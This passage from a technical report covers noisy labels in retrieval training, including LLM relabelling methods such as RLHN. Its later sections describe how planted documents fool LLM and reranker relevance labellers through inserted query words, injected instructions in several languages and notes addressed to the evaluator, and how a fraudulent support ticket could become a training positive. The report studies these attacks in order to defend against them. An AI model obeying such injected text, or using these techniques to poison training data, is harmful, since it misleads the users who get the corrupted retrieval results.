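Removing the ticket from the example stops the harm, but the retriever then learns little from the example because the remaining negatives are too easy. The loss falls from 0.91 to about 0.00005. To make the example useful, the developer has to replace the ticket with a true hard negative or use it as a second positive. A second positive helps most when the retriever currently gives it a low score, because training then covers a kind of relevant passage that the retriever would have missed.

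### Consistent errors and random ones

A simple model of a teacher's score shows why consistent errors are harder to get rid of:

t(q, d) = r(q, d) + b(d) + ε

The teacher's score for query q and passage d can be written as t = r + b + ε, where r is the true relevance, b is a consistent preference for certain kinds of passage, and ε is a random error that averages zero. A student that learns to predict t from many examples ends up close to r + b, because the random errors cancel out. If ε typically has a size of 0.2, its average over 400 similar examples is about 0.2/√400, or 0.01. Averaging does not reduce b, so a preference of 0.05 for manual pages stays at 0.05 however many examples the student sees.

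More data therefore helps with random errors but not with a preference. Margin MSE, the loss that compares gaps between scores, removes part of the problem. If the positive and the negative are both manual pages, b cancels out of the gap. But if one is a manual page and the other a ticket, the preference stays in the gap and the student learns it.

Random errors also do harm, because they waste training examples, and at a low temperature a single wrong label can dominate the loss for its example. False negatives from unjudged passages are not random, because they fall on the passages that most resemble the positive. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which concerns models that detect unsupported answers, makes a similar distinction. It simulates 15% wrong labels in its training data, sometimes by flipping labels at random and sometimes by imitating human errors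 that depend on the example. The retrieval studies in this section did not compare equal amounts of random and consistent errors, so the case against consistent errors rests more on the argument above than on measurement.

A test set labelled by the same teacher can hide a consistent error. Suppose a teacher chooses the wrong passage for 20 of 100 test queries, always because it scores manual pages too high. A student that copies the teacher perfectly gets 100% on the teacher's test but only 80% on a test with correct labels. A retriever that finds the right passage for all 100 queries gets 80% on the teacher's test. A developer who relied on that test would choose the worse retriever. If the teacher's 20 errors were random, the student could not have learned to repeat them, so it too would lose points on the teacher's test.

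The product search evaluation in *Negative Data Mining for Contrastive Learning in Dense Retrieval at IKEA.com* (2026) shows how a developer can guard against this. A language model scored every product in both offline test sets from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as relevant. One test set used 70 new queries about product categories held out from training, written by the same process as the training queries. This test can show whether the retriever handles queries like those in its training data, but not whether such queries resemble what customers type.

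The IKEA researchers therefore had people check the model's relevance labels for another 100 queries from real search logs, and the people agreed with the model 93% of the time. They also compared the new retriever with the old one on live traffic for two weeks. Live behaviour is the most independent of the three checks because customers do not know the model's labels, although clicks and purchases have their own biases. The 93% agreement suggests that few labels are wrong, but it does not show whether the disagreements are scattered or concentrated in one type of product.

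*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) separated the two sources of error in another field, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. The researchers used a frontier language model to relabel a standard training set, then retrained three existing systems, changing only the labels. Scores rose by several points, although systems of this type had scored between 79% and 83% for a decade. The test labels did not come from the relabelling, so the gain cannot be due to the systems reproducing the frontier model's labels.

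### Filtering synthetic queries

In consistency filtering, a model writes a query from a passage, and the developer runs the query through an existing retriever. The developer keeps the query and passage as a training pair only if the passage is among the first few results. In the orange-light example, the developer would drop the pair if the manual's page on status lights ranked first and the ticket twentieth.

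However, the filter depends on the existing retriever's rankings. If the ticket ranks first because it uses the same words as the query, the filter keeps the pair even if the ticket contains no answer. The filter also drops correct pairs whose passages the existing retriever ranks too low, although training on those pairs could improve it most. A developer who allows the passage to rank anywhere in the top 20 keeps more of these difficult pairs, but also more wrong ones.

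A check that takes less compute, like the similarity filter for the Qwen3 embedding models, compares only the query and its own passage. Dinzinger and colleagues publish a similarity score for each question-answer pair so that others can filter the pairs. They say the score helps find ambiguous ones, such as the podiatry question. But a ticket that only repeats the question would also get a high score.

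Dropping a bad pair also discards its query, which may be good. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on relabelling, describes an earlier pipeline, Gecko, that avoids this. After a model writes a query, Gecko retrieves candidate passages and has a language model choose the positives and hard negatives from them. The manual's page on status lights could then replace the ticket as the positive for the orange-light query.

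### Choosing safer negatives

*RocketQA* introduced a widely copied way of removing false negatives in 2020. The researchers first trained a bi-encoder on the labelled positives, with other questions' positives as negatives. They used it to retrieve passages for each training question and trained a cross-encoder on the results. The cross-encoder then scored the top passages, and only those scoring below 0.1 could serve as hard negatives for a new bi-encoder. Finally, the cross-encoder labelled passages for a large collection of new questions, marking those that scored above 0.9 as positives and those below 0.1 as negatives. When the researchers checked a sample of these labels by hand, more than 90% were correct.

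They measured the effect on MS MARCO with MRR@10. This metric gives each question a score of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the top ten contain none, and averages the scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, the first bi-encoder scored 33.3. Adding unfiltered hard negatives lowered the score to 26.0, which fits the worked example, while adding filtered ones raised it to 36.4. The extra questions then raised it to 37.0.

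The cross-encoder was trained on the same incomplete labels. Its negatives were random picks from the top 1,000 unlabelled results for each question, which probably helped, because false negatives are rarer further down the list. But the method discards every passage that scores between 0.1 and 0.9, including many of the most instructive negatives.

NV-Retriever, a method from 2024, sets the limit relative to the positive instead. *NV-Embed* (2024), which adopted it, gives the rule as

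highest allowed negative score = 0.95 × positive's score

A teacher retrieval model supplies the scores. If they matched those in the worked example, the limit would be 0.76, which would exclude the ticket at 0.82. The guard in the Qwen3 embedding models allows negatives to score up to 0.1 above the positive, so it would keep the ticket. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes models that search images of document pages and still use the 0.95 limit.

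The rule takes little compute and needs no language model, but the score alone cannot separate relevant passages from hard negatives. A relevant ticket in unusual wording might score 0.60 and remain labelled as a negative, while an irrelevant manual page on a very similar fault might score 0.78 and be discarded. A mislabelled positive also distorts the limit. If the positive is a ticket that scores only 0.40 because it doesn't answer the query, the limit falls to 0.38 and excludes nearly every hard negative.

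Another approach keeps doubtful passages in the loss but gives them less weight. In a generic form of such a confidence-weighted loss,

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ wᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) ) ]

i runs over the negatives, and wᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 for how confident the developer is that passage i is irrelevant. A weight of 0 removes the passage, and a weight of 1 treats it as an ordinary negative. In the worked example, a weight of 0.1 for the ticket reduces its share of the total from 60% to 13%, so the push on it falls by nearly four fifths. The ticket still receives nearly all of the downward push that remains, because the other negatives are so easy. The loss is also only as good as its weights. If they come from a teacher that is confidently wrong about tickets, the weighting changes nothing.

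Labels from different sources may also need different weights. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), which studies systems that find names in text, distinguishes labels that are missing, false, of the wrong type or only partly correct. It cites evidence that the mix of errors depends on who or what did the labelling. Similarly, in retrieval, a human assessor who reads only a few passages mostly leaves false negatives, whereas a model that writes queries can also create false positives.

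Writing negatives from scratch has worked less well than mining them, although it seems to avoid the problem of unlabelled passages. *Don't Retrieve, Generate* tested hard negatives that four language models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, wrote from a query and its positive. Across ten datasets, a small retriever trained on these negatives consistently did worse than retrievers trained on negatives that BM25 or a cross-encoder had selected from the corpus. A larger language model did not guarantee better negatives, as the 14-billion-parameter model outperformed the 30-billion one.

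### Relabelling with language models

Thakur and colleagues corrected the labels with a method called RLHN (relabelling hard negatives). They started from a popular collection of 1.6 million training pairs and cut it to seven datasets with 680,000 pairs, after finding that some of the others lowered retrieval scores. For each query, GPT-4o-mini then compared up to 25 hard negatives with the query and its positives. If it found a false negative, GPT-4o repeated the check. Using the cheaper GPT-4o-mini first keeps the cost down, and the second check by GPT-4o, the better model, removes many of the false alarms.

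They tried three ways of using the results. The first was to drop every training example that contained a false negative, the second was to remove only the false negatives, and the third was to relabel them as positives. In the third, they also dropped examples with more than seven false negatives, because the query was probably ambiguous. One such query was "what color is amber urine?"

The table shows results for E5-base, a retriever with 110 million parameters, together with two methods that do not use GPT-4o. BEIR is a collection of test sets built by people, and the middle column covers the seven of its datasets that were not used in training. AIR-Bench consists of test sets that language models generated without human involvement. All scores are average nDCG@10.

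| Method | BEIR, 16 datasets | BEIR, 7 unseen datasets | AIR-Bench, 5 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.368 |
| Drop affected examples | 0.506 | 0.423 | 0.364 |
| Remove false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.374 |
| Turn false negatives into positives (RLHN) | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.386 |
| 0.95 limit on negative scores | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.376 |
| Imitate a cross-encoder's scores | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.401 |

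Dropping the affected examples removed about half of the training set but lowered the BEIR average by only 0.2 points, so those examples had been adding very little. Relabelling the false negatives as positives gained 0.7 points on BEIR and 2.0 on the unseen datasets. (The paper's text gives 3.2 points for the unseen datasets, but its table does not support this.) With Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger retriever, relabelling raised the BEIR average from 0.504 to 0.518, while only removing the false negatives lowered it to 0.502, so the new positives were the more valuable part of the correction.

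E5-base's scores rose on nine of the 16 BEIR datasets. Its score on Robust04, an unseen dataset of news articles, rose from 0.442 to 0.497, which accounts for about 40% of the total gain on unseen data. On the nine datasets outside the unseen group, the average fell from 0.573 to 0.570. The score on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, fell by 2.4 points. These drops may have occurred because some test sets, like the training sets, leave relevant passages unlabelled. A retriever that learns to find such passages would then lose points for returning them.

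Rerankers also improved, but less than retrievers did. When Thakur and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reranker on the corrected data, its average score on BEIR rose from 0.575 to 0.583, and its average on the unseen datasets rose from 0.479 to 0.497. They suggest that cross-encoders may be more robust to false negatives than retrievers are.

A retriever trained to imitate a cross-encoder scored within 0.1 points of one trained on RLHN's relabelled data on BEIR, and 1.5 points higher on AIR-Bench. The comparison is not entirely even, because the first retriever trained with 15 hard negatives per query and the second with seven. With nine, the second reached 0.518 on BEIR. The AIR-Bench result is also harder to interpret because models wrote that test. The first retriever may be better at those subjects, or its teacher may have similar biases to the models that built the test. The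 BEIR results are stronger evidence for relabelling because GPT-4o did not help label those test sets.

Dinzinger and colleagues found that training their retriever to imitate a teacher model improved it more reliably than contrastive training in languages other than English, but often made it worse in English. They also report that false negatives remained a problem even after a cross-encoder had scored the candidates, and that random negatives still performed well with the contrastive loss.

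RLHN is affordable for a small company. Thakur and colleagues put the maximum cost at about $300 for GPT-4o-mini and $3,000 for GPT-4o. For MS MARCO, that is about half a cent per training pair, so the router company could check 1,000 pairs for about $5 at 2025 prices. Thakur and colleagues considered GPT-4o impractical for sets of 1 million to 10 million pairs and suggested open models instead.

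### Open models as correctors

Choi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B, an open model, and changed the question it answers. For each query, the model reads the positive and up to ten hard negatives. It copies out the one to three sentences in each passage that best answer the query, or reports that there are none. It then ranks these extracts by how directly and correctly they answer the query, and the ranking determines the new labels:

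- A negative whose extract ranks above the positive's becomes a positive.
- A negative whose extract ranks below the positive's is removed.
- A negative without an extract stays a negative.

The second rule removes partly relevant passages, because either label could be wrong for them. In the help desk example, a ticket with the full fix might become a positive, a ticket that only suggests restarting the router would be removed, and a ticket about invoices would stay a negative.

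With these labels, E5-base scored 0.521 on BEIR, compared with 0.515 for RLHN and 0.508 for the original labels. On the seven unseen datasets, it scored 0.446, almost the same as RLHN's 0.445. A larger retriever, LG-ANNA-Embedding, improved from 0.546 to 0.554. When the model ranked whole passages instead of extracts, E5-base scored 0.516, so the extracts account for some of the gain.

Choi and colleagues also claim that relabelling and removal work much better together than alone, but the evidence for E5-base is doubtful. Their 16 scores for relabelling alone match, to three decimal places, the scores that Thakur and colleagues published for a different method, removing the false negatives found by GPT-4o-mini. This is probably a copying error. For LG-ANNA-Embedding, removal alone gave 0.547, relabelling alone 0.551 and both together 0.554, which suggests a smaller benefit from combining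 them.

A weaker corrector can do more harm than good. The table shows the results when Choi and colleagues used smaller versions of Qwen3 as the corrector. It gives agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which is explained below.

| Corrector | Negatives turned into positives, per query | Negatives removed, per query | Agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.312 |
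| Qwen3-14B | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.341 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.373 |

The smallest model changed seven of every ten negatives, and the retriever trained on its labels scored 0.501 on BEIR, lower than with the original labels. The model consistently errs towards judging that a passage contains an answer, so a high number of corrections doesn't show that it relabelled the data well.

### Errors in the corrections

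Cohen's kappa measures how often two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random but kept the same overall proportions. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If two labellers each call 90% of passages irrelevant, they would agree on 82% by chance. Agreement of 93%, the figure from IKEA, would then give a kappa of only 0.61.

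Thakur and colleagues had three people judge 670 pairs of queries and hard negatives without seeing the models' answers. Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.320 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.390 for GPT-4o. Choi and colleagues used a different sample of 500 pairs, so their figures are not directly comparable with these. The values in both studies are modest, so many labels could be disputed, including some of the false negatives counted at the start of this section. Both studies drew their samples from queries in which a model had already found a false negative, where the decisions are probably harder than usual.

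GPT-4o made one of its errors on the question "Which is a food magazine, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*?" It labelled passages about two other food magazines as relevant. These passages are on the right subject but don't help answer the question. Training on such labels would teach a retriever to return passages like these, which is what hard negatives are supposed to prevent.

Cross-encoders disagree with GPT-4o as well. Thakur and colleagues tested whether six rerankers would rank the passages that GPT-4o had flagged above the other hard negatives. The best reranker for each dataset did so for only 52.5% of the flagged passages on FiQA and 63.8% on HotpotQA. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the rerankers had learned from the same faulty training sets. But the test treats GPT-4o's labels as correct, so some of the disagreement may be due to GPT-4o's mistakes.

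RLHN does not check the original positives. Thakur and colleagues trust them because a human assessor chose them, and they expect false positives to be rarer and less important than false negatives. But one of their own examples contains a false positive. For a question about when the main professional ice hockey league began, the passage labelled positive gives 1997, while a passage labelled irrelevant gives the correct year, 1917. RLHN relabels the second passage as positive but keeps the first, so the retriever learns to return both answers.

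Choi and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. They instruct the model to rank an extract below the positive's extract if the two give different answers, whichever is correct. The 1917 passage would therefore be removed from the negatives but could not become a positive. For a company whose products change, the labelled positive may be an old manual with an outdated reset procedure. The new manual would then be removed from the negatives because it contradicts the old one, while other copies of the old procedure could become positives.

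Positives are even harder to trust when a model wrote the queries, because no person has confirmed that the passages answer them. The help desk would have to check its positives separately, starting with pairs whose passage is a ticket, since many tickets describe a problem without solving it. It should also keep the old labels and record which model changed them, so that it can undo a bad round of corrections.

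Relabelling also lets the corrector turn a passage into a positive, which the retriever will then learn to return, whereas a filter can only remove passages. When the text isn't poisoned, the main risk is that the retriever learns the corrector's biases. An attacker who knows those biases could write a passage to exploit them.

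## Documents that fool the model that labels them

An attacker can plant a document written to get the wrong label. The labelling models in the previous section grade a passage by reading it, so whoever wrote the passage has some influence on the grade. In the earlier formula for a teacher's score, t = r + b + ε, the attacker writes the passage to make the bias term b as large as possible. The attacker doesn't need access to the training set or the labelling model.

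### Query words and claims of relevance

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from four companies, all from 2024 or earlier. The models graded 4,222 passages for 129 queries from TREC, an evaluation programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Human assessors had already graded each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), with 2 or 3 counting as relevant. Each model graded the passages with three prompts. One gave only the scale, one also asked for an explanation, and one asked how useful the passage would be for a report.

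The assessors marked 33% of the passages relevant. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 marked 53%, Llama 3 70B 63%, Command-R+ 84% and GPT-4o 32%. The assessors agreed with 92% of GPT-4's "irrelevant" labels but only 56% of its "relevant" ones. Its errors therefore mostly help an attacker who wants a passage accepted.

The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, and those it correctly rejected contained 69%. To test whether the words themselves caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues inserted each query into 100 randomly chosen words. GPT-4 with the basic prompt rated about 26% of these meaningless passages perfectly relevant. Inserting queries into real but irrelevant passages raised the grade more often, though usually only to 1, which does not count as relevant. GPT-4o was much harder to fool, especially with random words.

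Adding a sentence that claimed the passage was relevant was less effective at fooling the models than adding the query's words. Of the larger models, only Command-R+ graded any passage of random words above 0 because of such a claim.

Good agreement with human assessors did not rule out either weakness. Across all combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between Cohen's kappa and the size of the errors on passages with inserted query words was −0.68, so agreement accounts for less than half of the variation. Labels produced with the basic prompt agreed fairly well with the assessors' labels, but models were easier to fool with that prompt than with the others. Average accuracy over mostly ordinary passages barely reveals this problem. If one passage in 1,000 is planted and the labeller gets every planted one wrong, its accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point.

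### Words that sway a reranker

Cross-encoders also supply labels when developers use them to filter negatives or train a student model to imitate their scores. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) studied one such reranker, monoT5, in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*. MonoT5 uses a fixed prompt that contains the query, the document and a field for relevance, and its score is the probability that the next word is "true". The attacker adds words from the prompt to a document, and needs to know the prompt but not the user's query or the model's weights.

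Repeating one such word five times at the start of a passage raised the passage an average of 64 places among 1,000 candidates in the base version of monoT5, on TREC queries from 2019, and improved the rank of 78% of passages. The average gains were 13 places in the small version and 15 in the large version. The same word did not help in the 3-billion-parameter version, but a different one raised passages by 42 places.

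The added words do not seem to raise a passage's rank by claiming that it is relevant. In the base version of the reranker, stating that the passage was not relevant raised it by 47 places, compared with 31 for stating that it was relevant. In the smallest version, a neutral control word raised it by 112 places. A filter that looks for claims of relevance would therefore miss some of the most effective additions.

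These attacks had a smaller effect on neural rankers without such a prompt, and they did not help the attacker against BM25, which penalises the extra length. They moved passages near the top of the list less than those further down. When only irrelevant passages contained the added text, monoT5's nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries fell from 0.70 to 0.67.

Parry and colleagues warn that the weakness also matters for automatic training labels. In the earlier Margin MSE example, the teacher scored the manual passage 0.90 and the customer's ticket 0.85. If added words raised the ticket's score to 0.95, the gap would change from 0.05 to −0.05, and the student would learn to rank the ticket above the manual.

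### A useful passage with one bad sentence

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, found that GPT-4o gave the top grade to at most 0.2% of irrelevant passages that contained query words. It was less reliable when a passage was on the right subject. When they added the query to passages that had scored 2, GPT-4o raised 46% of them to 3.

Relevant passages that contained an unrelated sentence also easily misled GPT-4o. When the sentence came at the start, GPT-4o still gave 53% of the passages a grade of 3 and 98% a grade of at least 2. When it came in the middle or at the end, about 31% received a 3. Adding a second unrelated sentence did not lower the grades. When GPT-4o had written the relevant part, it gave a 3 to between 93% and 100% of the passages.

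Some of these grades are correct. The scale defines a 2 as a passage that has some answer, possibly hidden among other material, which fairly describes a good passage with a stray sentence. But the attack can succeed even when the label is correct. Suppose the fraudster's ticket repeats the manual's restart steps and then gives the false support number. An honest assessor could well call it relevant, and the number would enter the training set as part of a positive. As with the grammar backdoor, the passage would pass a check of whether it answers the query.

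Tamber and Lin tried a defensive prompt with two extra rules. The labeller had to give a score of 0 to passages with harmful content irrelevant to the query, and could not give a score of 3 to passages with completely unrelated content. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on the 2019 queries, averaged over the position and number of added sentences.

| Added sentences | Graded 3, default prompt | Graded 3, defensive prompt | Graded 2 or 3, default prompt | Graded 2 or 3, defensive prompt |
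|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 42.5% | 9.8% | 96.6% | 89.5% |
| Potentially hateful | 24.0% | 0.9% | 76.9% | 16.9% |

The defensive prompt would help a developer who accepts only 3s as positives a lot, but it would do little against unrelated sentences for one who follows TREC and also accepts 2s. It also moved the model's grades further from human grades, raising the average difference from 0.56 to 0.64 on the 2019 queries and from 0.46 to 0.56 on the 2020 queries. Neither rule clearly covers a false support number, which looks harmless and relevant.

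Separate classifiers trained to find added text were also unreliable. One trained on hateful additions missed 12% to 26% of ordinary additions and flagged 12.6% of the clean passages in the FiQA finance collection, compared with at most 1.5% in the other collections. Tamber and Lin suspect that FiQA's informal, user-written language caused the higher rate. Support tickets are also informal, so such a filter might remove many clean ones.

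### Additions in other languages

In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) added text in eight languages to passages from the 2022 TREC collection. They measured the false-positive rate of two open models, which is how often each model rated a passage as more relevant than human judges did.

| Text added to the passage | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
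|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% |
| Query in English | 27% | 38% |
| Query in one of seven other languages | 25–31% | 30–36% |
| Instruction in English | 69% | 54% |
| Instruction in one of seven other languages | 18–38% | 31–62% |

(The paper's text gives lower starting rates of 19% and 23%, without explaining the difference.) Russian instructions misled Qwen3-32B more often than English ones, so a filter based on a list of suspicious English phrases would be a poor defence.

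Vo and colleagues found that instructions worked better than query words, whereas Alaofi and colleagues found the reverse. Alaofi and colleagues added a sentence that only asserted that the passage was relevant, while Vo and colleagues based their instructions on a competition for manipulating model judges. The studies also used different models, so they do not establish which method is generally stronger.

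Vo and colleagues then used PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model removes injected text before the labeller reads the passage. It reduced the false-positive rate for English instructions to 25% for GPT-OSS-20B and 30% for Qwen3-32B. PromptArmor usually missed inserted queries until the researchers told it to look for them, and it sometimes deleted legitimate text from clean passages. Even after filtering, natural-looking but irrelevant text raised Qwen3-32B's false-positive rate to as much as 35%, a modest increase over the starting rate. The fraudster's ticket is more like this kind of text than like an instruction. Vo and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

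### How current models do

The closest test of current models uses answers instead of retrieved passages. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, then added a note to the worse answer, addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 2.3% of the correct choices made by Claude Haiku 5.5 and by GPT-5.6 without reasoning. The figure was 1.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model run without reasoning.

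Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each answer without generating text. Their low cost makes them attractive for labelling millions of passages. The note reversed at most 4.7% of correct choices for five of them, but between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. The most vulnerable, Mercury-Decide, was among the five most accurate on ordinary comparisons, so a developer cannot assume that an accurate model will resist the note.

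No one has measured how often GPT-5.6 or Opus 5.5 would give a planted passage the wrong relevance label. Subramanian's test did not use inserted query words or a fluent false passage. The evidence on how models label ordinary text is mixed. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 gave passages higher grades than people did, especially when it reasoned first. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, also found inflated grades across several models, often with high confidence, so discarding uncertain labels cannot remove these errors. But in *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini graded very strictly.

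A model's resistance to these attacks also depends on its prompt. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and found that resistance varied considerably between prompt templates, even when all of them were clear and well structured. A developer should therefore test the exact combination of model and prompt that will produce the labels.

### From a filed ticket to a trained retriever

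In an earlier example, the retriever scored the planted ticket 0.85 for the wifi query, the manual 0.80 and an honest ticket 0.70, and both tickets became hard negatives. Suppose now that a labelling model checks whether either ticket is relevant. The honest ticket is unhelpful, but the planted one contains real restart steps as well as the false number.

The planted ticket can remain a negative, drop out of the example or become a positive. The table shows the resulting push on each score, calculated as before from the slope of the contrastive loss, with the temperature at 0.1 and no other negatives. These values apply when the developer uses one positive at a time and never treats another positive for the same query as a negative.

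| Label for the planted ticket | Positive in this step | Planted ticket | Manual | Honest ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Manual | down, 5.47 | up, 6.69 | down, 1.22 |
| Removed | Manual | none | up, 2.69 | down, 2.69 |
| Positive | Manual | none | up, 2.69 | down, 2.69 |
| Positive | Planted ticket | up, 1.82 | none | down, 1.82 |

If the planted ticket is relabelled as a positive, training pulls it towards the query instead of pushing it away. Just removing it from the negatives also helps the fraudster, because the retriever no longer learns to rank it below the manual. The rule that excludes negatives scoring above 95% of the positive's score would remove the ticket without a language model, because the ticket scores above the limit, which is 0.76 here.

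This path from planted text to a changed retriever is inferred from the training methods and the labelling tests, and no published experiment appears to have tested all of it. Alaofi and colleagues warn that wrong labels could bias the rankers trained on them, but they did not train one. Vo and colleagues leave the effect on RAG systems to future work.

The risk is worth taking seriously because a relabelling model looks for passages that match the question and appear to answer it, and a planted document has to do both anyway. Mining negatives from the top of the results also puts such documents in front of the model. The second check in the method of Thakur and colleagues may not help, because both of their models judge relevance and neither has the company's real support number to check against. Five planted tickets could all become positives, since the method allows up to seven per query.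 The manual would then be one of six positives, and a developer who picks among them at random would use it in only a sixth of the training steps for that query.

A planted passage could also change the labels of nearby passages. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes earlier evidence that when a model grades passages in batches, the relevance of the first ones influences its grades for the rest. Thakur and colleagues' labeller compares up to 25 negatives at a time, so a planted ticket might affect how it labels the genuine ticket.

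However, the labeller's input also includes the manual, so it may detect that a planted ticket contradicts it. The rule that Choi and colleagues use for conflicting answers would remove a ticket with a false reset procedure instead of promoting it. This protection is weaker if the ticket agrees with the manual and only adds a phone number, because there may be no contradiction to detect.

Promotion also changes little for the original query, because the planted ticket already ranks first. It would do more damage if the retriever learned to prefer similar tickets for other queries, and this effect could remain after staff deleted the ticket. One wrong positive among 1,000 training pairs may well have no noticeable effect. To find out how many wrong positives would have a noticeable effect, researchers could plant passages before relabelling, train one retriever on the resulting labels and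 another on the same labels with the planted positives removed, and compare the two on new queries.

### Testing the labeller with decoys

A company can mix decoys, passages whose correct label is known, into those it sends to the labeller. Alaofi and colleagues recommend the equivalent of the test questions that employers of human labellers use to catch careless work. If the labeller fails on a share f of decoys of a certain kind, the chance that it labels n of them all correctly is (1 − f)ⁿ. With GPT-4's 26% failure rate on random words, the chance that it labels ten decoys correctly is only 5%. With a failure rate of 2.3%, that chance is 79%, and the company would need about 130 decoys to reduce it to 5%.

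Decoys can only expose weaknesses that somebody thought to test for. GPT-4o would pass a test made of random words and inserted queries, yet give high grades to useful passages that contain a bad sentence. The company should therefore include pairs of passages that differ only in a false number or an inserted sentence. It should also decide in advance whether the labeller should reject the altered version, because a prompt that covers only relevance gives the labeller no reason to do so.

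Good decoys are difficult to make, and they must stay out of the training set. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examines whether models can tell that a newer document has replaced an older one. Its decoys are newer documents on the same topic, often with the same title, that leave the older one in force. The study did not control for how much the abstracts overlap, so a model might still separate the two groups without checking whether the older document had been replaced. The correct answers in the main data came from the publisher's records, mainly because earlier research had found serious errors in answer keys. In one clinical benchmark built with a language model's help, at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. For the help desk, the correct answers could come from a list of the company's real phone numbers and web addresses.

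### Requiring a second opinion

The company could require models from two different families to agree before it promotes a negative. Suppose one kind of planted ticket fools each model 20% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, both would accept such a ticket only 4% of the time. But if four fifths of the tickets that fool one model also fool the other, both accept it 16% of the time, and the second model adds little protection.

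Two models are likely to share some errors, because a planted passage relies on features that many models associate with relevance. Tamber and Lin compared a retriever, a reranker and GPT-4o, and found that many passages with an added sentence fooled more than one of them. Using models with different developers or architectures therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. The company can measure how many errors the models share by giving both the same decoys.

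Requiring agreement also discards good corrections. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026), which studies whether retrieved passages contain enough evidence for an answer, reports a kappa of only 0.44 between the models phi-4 and Qwen3-14B. Still, if both models have to agree, adding the second cannot increase the number of promotions. But an attacker could win a majority vote among several cheap models by fooling the weaker ones.

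### Human checks and limits on each source

People can catch manipulation that an automatic labeller misses. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* describes an entry to the 2024 TREC evaluation of RAG systems designed to exploit a publicly known automatic grading method. The entry ranked fifth by the automatic grades but 28th when people judged the results. It manipulated a test rather than poisoning a training set, but the grading task is similar to labelling training data.

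The company doesn't need people to check every label, since only a promotion can turn a planted ticket into a positive. Choi and colleagues' best corrector promoted 1.6 negatives per query, so 1,000 queries would produce about 1,600 promotions, which would take about 13 hours to check at 30 seconds each. If reviewers checked a random tenth and five of the 1,600 were planted, they would have only a 41% chance of seeing any of the five. They could instead start with promoted tickets and public web pages, where strangers can write.

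What a reviewer is asked matters as much as who the reviewer is. Alaofi and colleagues note that matching words influence people too, and a reviewer asked only whether the ticket is relevant may correctly answer yes. It would be more useful to ask whether the assistant should repeat everything in the ticket, provided the reviewer can look up the real support number.

A cap on promotions from any one source would limit the damage when the labeller and the reviewers both fail. The company might accept at most one promoted ticket per customer account for each query, and a small number per account overall. This would stop one account from supplying five of the six positives in the example. A fraudster with fifty accounts could get around it, so the company should also cap tickets that share a phone number or link. The manuals should be exempt because they are a single source but supply most of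 the correct answers. None of the labelling studies in this section tested such a cap.

A stricter rule would let the labeller remove tickets from the negatives but never relabel them as positives. In Thakur and colleagues' tests with a small retriever, removal alone brought less than half the gain of relabelling on BEIR. The company would lose some of the benefit of relabelling. For example, honest tickets that contain a better fix than the manual could not become positives. Both the cap and the stricter rule need a reliable record of who wrote each passage, which many training sets lack.

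## Tracking where documents and labels came from

A company can only cap the number of promoted tickets per customer account if it knows which account wrote each ticket. This information is part of a ticket's provenance, the recorded origin and processing history of a document or label. Provenance records also help a company find everything from a source that later proves bad, but they don't show whether a passage is true.

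### What a useful record holds

Staff should create the record when the text arrives, because they can't reconstruct much of it later. The table shows possible records for the fraudster's ticket and a label that marked the ticket as a positive.

| Record | Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Source | Customer account 4417, web form | Find everything else from that account |
| Document | Time of capture | 3 June, 14:02 | Separate text that arrived before a compromise from text that arrived after |
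| Document | Content hash | A code of 64 characters | Detect any later change |
| Document | Who could edit it | The customer for a day, then support staff | Work out who could have added a sentence |
| Document | Later changes | Staff merged it with another ticket on 5 June | Recover the earlier version |
| Label | Teacher and version | Model name and release date | Redo the labels if the teacher proves unreliable |
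| Label | Prompt | Relevance prompt, version 3 | Repeat the judgement |
| Label | Source passages | The ticket and every other passage in the prompt | Find other labels that the ticket may have influenced |
| Label | Correction | "Irrelevant" became "relevant" on 9 June | Undo the change |

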